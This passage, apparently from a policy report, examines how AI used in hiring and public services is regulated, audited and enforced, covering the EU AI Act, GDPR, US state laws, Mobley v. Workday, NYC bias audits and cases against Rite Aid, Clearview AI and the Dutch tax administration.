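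Some deployers may have no duties even after the new date, because the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before then only if its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, one unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore start using an older ranking tool in 2028 and have no duties under Article 26. Providers update software often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to describe their updates as minor.

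### Older law that already binds deployers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is higher than the AI Act's maximum for breaching Article 26.

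The word "solely" lets employers argue that the rule doesn't apply because a recruiter made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a company that computes a hiring score could be making the decision, and both it and the employer would be responsible under data protection law. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows most solely automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

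The GDPR also requires an organisation to assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A private employer not covered by Article 27 of the AI Act will therefore usually have to write a data protection assessment of its ranking tool. It normally keeps this assessment private and consults the regulator only if a high risk remains.

European equality law prohibits employers from using a tool that puts one sex, ethnic group or age group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless they can justify the practice. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it, but those facts are hard to get. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, though a national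 court could count the company's refusal to tell her against it. An applicant who doesn't know that an employer used a ranking tool is in a worse position than Meister, because they don't know to ask about it.

Consumer law binds banks, airlines and shops, though it is little use to job applicants. A deployer can breach the rules on unfair commercial practices if its chatbot misleads customers about a refund. Under the EU's revised consumer credit rules, which apply from November 20, 2026, people can ask for a human to review a lender's decision if the lender assessed their creditworthiness by automated means.

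Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. This is close to the strict liability that Nissenbaum recommended in 1996. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job opportunity. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer only if it has substantially modified the product. The Commission had proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier to sue deployers and others for carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

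### People who run AI for themselves

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The Commission treats use as professional if it brings regular economic benefit. A job seeker who runs a personal AI agent to search for vacancies, write applications and email recruiters probably has no deployer duties, although her aim is to earn money. A freelance recruiter who ran the same agent for clients would be a deployer, and if the agent screened candidates, it would be a high-risk system. When employees use AI under their employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer.

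In the job seeker's case, the provider carries the duties that remain under the Act. If the agent exchanges messages directly with recruiters, the provider must design it to make clear to them that they are dealing with AI. The provider must also comply with the bans on certain systems, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties. If a defect in the agent destroys someone's personal files, the manufacturer may have to pay compensation under the new product liability rules. The job seeker is still liable under ordinary civil and criminal law, for example if she tells the agent to invent a degree.

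Nobody takes over the deployer's job of monitoring the system and stopping it when it goes wrong. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers may be able to do this work, but the maker of a downloadable agent may not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, and argues that providers should start by listing an agent's external actions, along with the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Personal agents usually won't be high-risk, so this problem would not keep them off the market.

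### American states and the dispute over pre-emption

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and AI-specific rules vary by state and city. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The independent audit requirement is stricter than the AI Act, which lets providers of hiring tools assess their own products. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool's score meets this test if it is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer may therefore fall outside the law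 if it says its recruiters weigh all factors equally.

Colorado came closest to the European approach and then retreated. Its 2024 act would have required deployers of high-risk systems, including ordinary private employers, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, so no deployer had to comply with the original.

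The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, in areas such as employment and education. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires transparency and documentation and gives people certain rights over such decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessments. An employer in Colorado will have to disclose more about its ranking tool, but the state's AI law will not require it to check whether the tool is fair. The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. According to Greenberg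 Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date.

Texas and Illinois law differ on whether AI discrimination has to be deliberate to be illegal. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that unequal results alone don't prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. An Illinois law that took effect on the same day bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell people that they use AI. An employer whose ranking tool had picked up an unintended bias against women would violate the Illinois law but probably not the Texas act.

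The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lowenstein Sandler says the order is one of the things that have made Colorado's position less clear. Goodwin links both Colorado's retreat and the EU's delay to wider worries about overregulation. But an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

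Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies selling the same software everywhere shouldn't have to follow up to 50 sets of rules. The argument has some force, since the four laws described above define terms differently and set different requirements for the same ranking tool. Replacing state rules with a federal law that sets its own duties would simplify compliance, but banning state rules without replacing them would leave applicants to rely on discrimination laws that predate AI. Those older laws are at issue in the most important American case on AI hiring.

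### Who answers in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. This was unusual because the federal statutes he relied on mainly regulate employers. These statutes ban both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral-looking practice screens out a protected group disproportionately and the employer cannot justify it.

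Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 she dismissed his claims of deliberate discrimination and allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. Title VII, a civil rights statute, counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and the statutes on age and disability have similar wording. Lin reasoned that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting applicants. She read the complaint as alleging that the software took part in decisions rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

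Workday has a serious objection. An agent normally acts under its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect or direct the software's decision rules, so Workday would look more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that what matters is the right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. This seems a good answer, and it also makes it hard for employers to claim that the vendor was in charge, since they could have checked and overruled the tool.

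Under the agency theory, the supplier can therefore be sued as well as the employer, which remains bound by the same statutes. Chang would not extend the theory to every supplier. A company that provides a searchable database of applicants only supplies a tool, whereas one that scores applicants takes part in the decision. The provider of the ranking tool would be liable under this test. The AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way, but does so by giving the provider and the deployer separate duties that apply before anyone is harmed.

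In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this preliminary step as a low bar. The group could be very large, since Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

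The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Neither step changed the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Workday has also relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Chang argues that the decision does not weaken the agency theory, which rests on the wording of Title VII and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

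The age claim is more open to challenge. According to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers California, have agreed. Lin rejected the argument, and according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* she refused in the summer of 2026 to let Workday appeal immediately. Workday may raise the question again after a final judgment.

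On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, including those of plaintiffs who live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a connection to California because Workday designs and operates its screening tools there. If that reasoning stands, one state's law could protect applicants nationwide when the vendor is based in that state. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs will need data on how the software treated different groups of applicants, and Workday and its customers hold most of it.

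## How overseers get evidence about a deployed system

Knowles and Richards point out that laws on discrimination, data protection, product safety and consumer protection already cover most public worries about AI, and might offer decent protection if they were easier to enforce. One reason they are hard to enforce against AI is that people rarely go to court over discrimination they can't detect. Derek Mobley knew whose software had screened his applications, but many rejected applicants don't know that software was involved.

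An investigator can miss discrimination that works through a proxy, a piece of data that stands in for another. Suppose the provider removes sex from the ranking tool's data, but the tool learns to mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. An investigator who read the list of inputs would find nothing about sex. To detect the discrimination, they would have to compare the results for men and women, which requires records of the applicants' sex.

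The employer may not be able to explain the scores either. The provider holds the training data and the test results, and may treat both as trade secrets. But the provider may not know where the employer set its cut-off or whether recruiters read the applications below it. An overseer that questions only one of them can miss the problem even if the answers are honest.

### Records and registers

Knowles and Richards want providers to write documentation for outside auditors. Providers already document their systems, but mostly for their own staff and for customers who build the systems into products. Auditors and providers would have to agree on which statistics count as evidence of fairness before auditors could use such documents. Auditors would also need something like case law, a collection of decisions on particular systems that they could cite in later decisions. Knowles and Richards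 suggest starting this collection with hypothetical systems.

Good documentation would show where the ranking tool's training data came from, how the provider tested the tool and what uses the provider warned against. But this is the provider's own account, and it mostly describes the tool before the employer starts using it. Knowles and Richards accept that a sound component can end up in an untrustworthy system, and that staff may be able to correct for a biased component.

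Logs cover the period when a system is in use. The ranking tool's logs could show every score and how often a recruiter overruled the ranking, which would help the ICO decide whether humans have a meaningful part in the decisions. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that overseers arrive too late unless companies keep records as events happen. But logs cannot show why a recruiter agreed with the tool, and they may not include applicants' sex or ethnicity. The company also controls the logs, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

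An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems an organisation uses, with a short description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. In *Outsider Oversight*, a review of what AI auditing could learn from other fields, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write that Americans have to rely on more scattered disclosures. For example, a New York law requires the police to publish which surveillance technologies they use, and journalists can search a database of government algorithms called Algorithm Tips.

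The AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most listed high-risk systems in an EU database. Private employers will have no such duty, though the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants will have to register the tool itself. An applicant could find the tool in the database without learning which employers use it. Registers also depend on officials filling them in, and British government departments were slow to fill in theirs even after ministers made it mandatory in 2024. Even a complete register would not show which systems were harming people.

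### Complaints, insiders and outside tests

Complaints can help overseers find harm. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about American nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and reports of vaccine side effects pointed to real safety problems. But some groups complain more than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad street conditions to their city, yet early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator seem to have come more often from minority neighbourhoods. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat the number of complaints as a measure of harm.

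People also need to know something about a system to complain about it. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks people who report a breach of the city's hiring law to name the tool and its type. An applicant whose employer illegally failed to tell her about the tool probably can't do that.

Whistleblowers can reveal what managers knew and chose to ignore, which documents and tests rarely show, but they take a serious risk in doing so. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. Still, regulators can't count on an insider coming forward, and one who does may know only part of how the system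 works. A recruiter, for example, may know about the cut-off but nothing about the model.

Journalists and academics can test systems they can access from outside. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that commercial face analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The American standards agency NIST had tested facial recognition for years without measuring such differences. When it did measure them, some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Repeated outside tests also showed that Facebook kept delivering job and housing adverts in a discriminatory way after promising to stop.

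The ranking tool would be harder to test, because applicants can't query it directly. A journalist would have to send employers pairs of applications that differed only in, say, a career break, and would see the rejections but not the scores. Outside testers also face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

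Courts and regulators can force a company to hand over evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, supervisory authorities can demand a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from food to finance, found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, and called the lack of such access the most significant weakness of AI auditing. The AI Act doesn't give researchers or journalists a right to data, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

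Companies can still influence what inspectors see. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods. The accounting firm PwC missed major violations in its audits of working conditions, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. Regulators also need complaints and outside tests to help them decide whom to inspect.

### The New York bias audit in numbers

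New York City's hiring law requires one particular kind of evidence every year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose the ranking tool produces these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
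| Men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 |

Women get through at 70% of the rate for men. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb. New York City's rule cites those guidelines but sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. The employer could publish the 0.70 ratio on its website and keep using the tool. Discrimination law would still apply, and the figure might help someone who sued, but few employers have published an audit.

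If a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure doesn't show how the groups are represented among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the top 50 could all be men. In that case, an employer that read only those 50 applications would interview no women.

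When a group is small, one person's score can change its ratio substantially. In the department's made-up audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median, and a fourth would raise the ratio to 0.44. The department sets no test of statistical significance. It lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if the group makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the exclusion and report the group's numbers.

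An employer can also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool if it has contributed its own data. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one employer, a ratio of 0.50, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women for the other employers combined. The pooled rates are 51% for men and 48% for women, so the published ratio is 0.94.

The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so the audit would miss the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. The audit also leaves out people whose sex or ethnicity the employer doesn't know, and the department forbids auditors to infer either. In one of the department's examples, the auditor counts about 2,600 applicants and excludes 250. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large enough sample.

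### Kinds of audit and levels of access

A company can audit its own system, commission an outsider to do it, or face an audit by someone it neither chose nor paid. Internal auditors can see the code and data and may be able to fix a problem before release, but their employer can overrule or silence them. Independent auditors can choose what to investigate, but without legal powers they may see little of the system.

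Commissioned audits vary the most. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may in practice be no different from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in or close to this work, and warned that without common standards it is hard to verify claims that a system has been audited.

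An audit's value also depends on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access, which would reveal different things about the ranking tool.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | Whether adding a career break lowers a score |
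| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How confident the model was in its output |
| White-box | The full model, with the ability to retrain it | Whether the model internally represents applicants' sex |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, details of use | Whether most past hires in the data were men, and where the employer set its cut-off |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead. Testers cannot try every input, a system can pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a provider that knows the test cases can adjust the system's outputs for them. White-box access allows stronger checks. For example, if a program trained to recover applicants' sex from the ranking tool's internal state failed to do so, that would be better evidence that the tool ignores sex than its results on a set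 of sample applications. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting models remain imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, because the results show how the system actually behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that auditors often need more. For the ranking tool, the most useful extra access is probably outside-the-box. Disparate impact law concerns outcomes, and an auditor with the scores, the cut-off and the applicants' demographic data could measure them without examining the model's internals. White-box access matters more for finding rare failures that ordinary tests would miss.

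Providers object that auditors might leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. NIST already tests facial recognition through an interface that protects companies' models. It therefore seems better to address the risk of leaks by putting conditions on auditors' access than by refusing it.

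### Who pays the auditor, and who licenses them

New York's rule disqualifies auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The audited company can still choose and pay its auditor, and the department has no list of approved auditors. Even an honest auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient, because a client that dislikes the result can hire someone else next year.

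Evidence from other fields suggests that auditors' ties to those they inspect can make them more lenient. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, cited by Raji and colleagues, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid by a central fund rather than by the factories they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. Car owners tend to pick lenient inspectors when they have a choice. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Forcing companies to change auditors might help, but the evidence is mixed, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that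 a central fund pay the auditor.

The same conflict of interest is part of a dispute in Washington over the companies that develop the most advanced models. The rules under debate would not apply to an employer that uses a ranking tool, but they could influence who counts as a qualified AI auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* reported in September 2026 that AI companies had in many cases paid their outside reviewers for other work and hired away the reviewers' staff. It proposed that the companies fund an independent non-profit to pay evaluators. That month Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish, with limited redactions.

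The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), a new Commerce Department official would license and oversee private "independent verification organizations", and would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. These organisations would assess the largest developers on an ongoing basis (BillTrack50). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

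Anthropic circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department under the draft, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. The car inspections make this plausible. The limit on payment would not prevent it, because an evaluator who reported problems would keep the fee but could lose the next contract. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording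 on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Supporters of private evaluators think competition can also raise quality. Policy Gradients argues that the FRONTIER Act would attract former AI engineers and insurance experts, who would build track records. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Anthropic's draft also relies on competition but does not require a licence.

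Raji and colleagues' review found only weak support for licensing. Several studies found that stricter licensing of accountants and dentists did not improve the quality of their work, and licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body, combined with training and common standards. Accreditation can be taken away. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw it from an auditor who certified a food supplier later linked to an outbreak. The power to disqualify poor auditors probably matters most, and self-certification gives little assurance that anyone has it.

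### Technical standards

An audit compares what a system does with what it ought to do, so auditors need clear requirements. The AI Act requires an employer to use "sufficiently representative" data, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a dataset qualifies. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Where standards are vague, a company can also shop around for an auditor whose interpretation suits it.

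The AI Act's harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail, but they are late, which helped to delay the Act's high-risk rules. A high-risk system that conforms to one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. According to a European Parliament briefing updated on October 21, 2026, only one standard had appeared, earlier that month, and the rest were still in development.

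That standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider follows. An auditor could use it to check whether the ranking tool's provider has a process for testing for bias, but not to decide how much bias is too much.

Raji and colleagues found that more detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. New York's rule is precise enough that any two auditors should calculate the same ratio from the same scores. An auditor who calculates only that ratio has met the city's minimum requirements, even if the 50 top-ranked applicants are all men.

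## How breaches are found and punished

An employer that skips New York's bias audit risks a fine only if somebody notices. To judge whether such a law works in practice, it helps to know who discovered a breach, what power they had, what followed, and how long it took.

### New York City's hiring law

Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that used one unaudited tool for a year could owe $547,500 at the maximum rate. The total could be higher if the city counted violations by applicant or job advert, which the law neither requires nor rules out.

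In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 267 employers with vacancies in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ in warehouses or restaurants.

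The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. An employer with no public notice may have emailed one to applicants. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that broke the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

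The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths mark. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit may be rational, since a lawsuit based on a bad ratio could cost far more than the city's fine, and the city may never notice that a report is missing.

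The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. It knew of them from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

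Sources disagree about whether the department may investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller concluded it may do so but rarely does. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, since the department could at least review published audits without waiting for a complaint, though compelling an employer to reveal an unpublished audit is harder.

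The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to look systematically for breaches that nobody has reported, or to investigate fully all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department relies mostly on complaints and applicants can't see the software they would be complaining about.

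In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first".

Her successor, Samuel Levine, is more aggressive. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early cases, including a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of these cases involves an AI hiring tool. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. But more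 than three years after enforcement began, the city does not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144.

At about the same time, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a hiring case under an older law. In 2020 iTutorGroup, which recruited online English tutors, rejected an applicant who then reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The Commission sued in 2022, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, which went to rejected applicants. The applicant could expose the alleged rule by applying twice because it was a simple age cutoff. If the software had only lowered older applicants' scores slightly, her second application might not have revealed the bias.

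### Facial recognition: Rite Aid and Clearview

Before he moved to New York, Levine ran the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a national regulator. In December 2023 the FTC settled a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter came in. *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023) reports that the system produced thousands of false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Staff followed wrongly identified customers around the store, searched them or told them to leave. According to the FTC's complaint, the people they searched included an 11-year-old girl.

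Rite Aid was the deployer and had bought the technology from outside vendors. One of the contracts disclaimed any warranty that the matches would be accurate. The FTC still held Rite Aid responsible for how it used the technology, and charged it with failing to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system, checking the quality of the photographs it used and training staff to handle errors. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) adds that the company had placed the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white residents were not the largest group.

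Enforcement was also slow. Rite Aid started using the system in 2012 and had switched it off by the time Reuters exposed it in July 2020. The FTC's settlement came nearly three and a half years later. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built with them. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the company also had to put safeguards on similar biometric systems and stop using any whose risks it could not control.

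The wrongly accused customers got no money from the settlement. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier. It had also violated a data security order that the FTC imposed in 2010 (Fortune, 2023). The new order may have done more to warn other retailers than to change Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025 with about three years of the ban left.

European regulators punished Clearview AI, an American provider they could not reach. The company collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking permission, and sells police forces a tool that matches faces against them. The New York Times brought Clearview to wide attention in January 2020. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking the GDPR, and France added €5.2 million the next year because it had ignored the first order. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in May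 2024 and issued four orders that effectively required it to end its operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

Clearview has apparently paid none of these fines. It has no office in the EU, according to heise online's *Clearview*, so regulators may have nothing there to seize. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes Clearview's chief legal officer calling the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable". "Unlawful" is disputable, since several European regulators have rejected Clearview's view that the GDPR does not cover it, but the decision has so far been close to unenforceable.

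Regulators can get around this problem by punishing the deployers, who are often within reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned other organisations to expect "hefty fines" if they work with the company, as Fortune (2024) reported. Regulators can also pursue Clearview's managers, who may want to travel to Europe. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable. The digital rights group noyb then filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could lead to prison sentences if prosecutors take it up, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

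Americans who sued Clearview at home got further. In March 2025 a court in Illinois approved a settlement that gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value, because Clearview could not afford to pay enough in cash. As a result, people who objected to Clearview's database now gain if the company does well.

### The Dutch benefits scandal and SyRI

When a government agency deploys AI, the bodies that check and punish the agency are usually other parts of the same state. Two Dutch cases that people often confuse had very different outcomes.

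The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the riskiest by hand. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. If officials found a problem, even a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare fee, they could demand the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost homes, jobs or marriages. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

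The model was only part of the cause. The tax administration had wrongly accused some parents before it introduced the model, and the demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law. But the model directed officials' suspicion towards foreign nationals and made the selection look neutral. Officials reviewing a high-scoring application did not know why it had scored high, according to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, so human review offered little protection.

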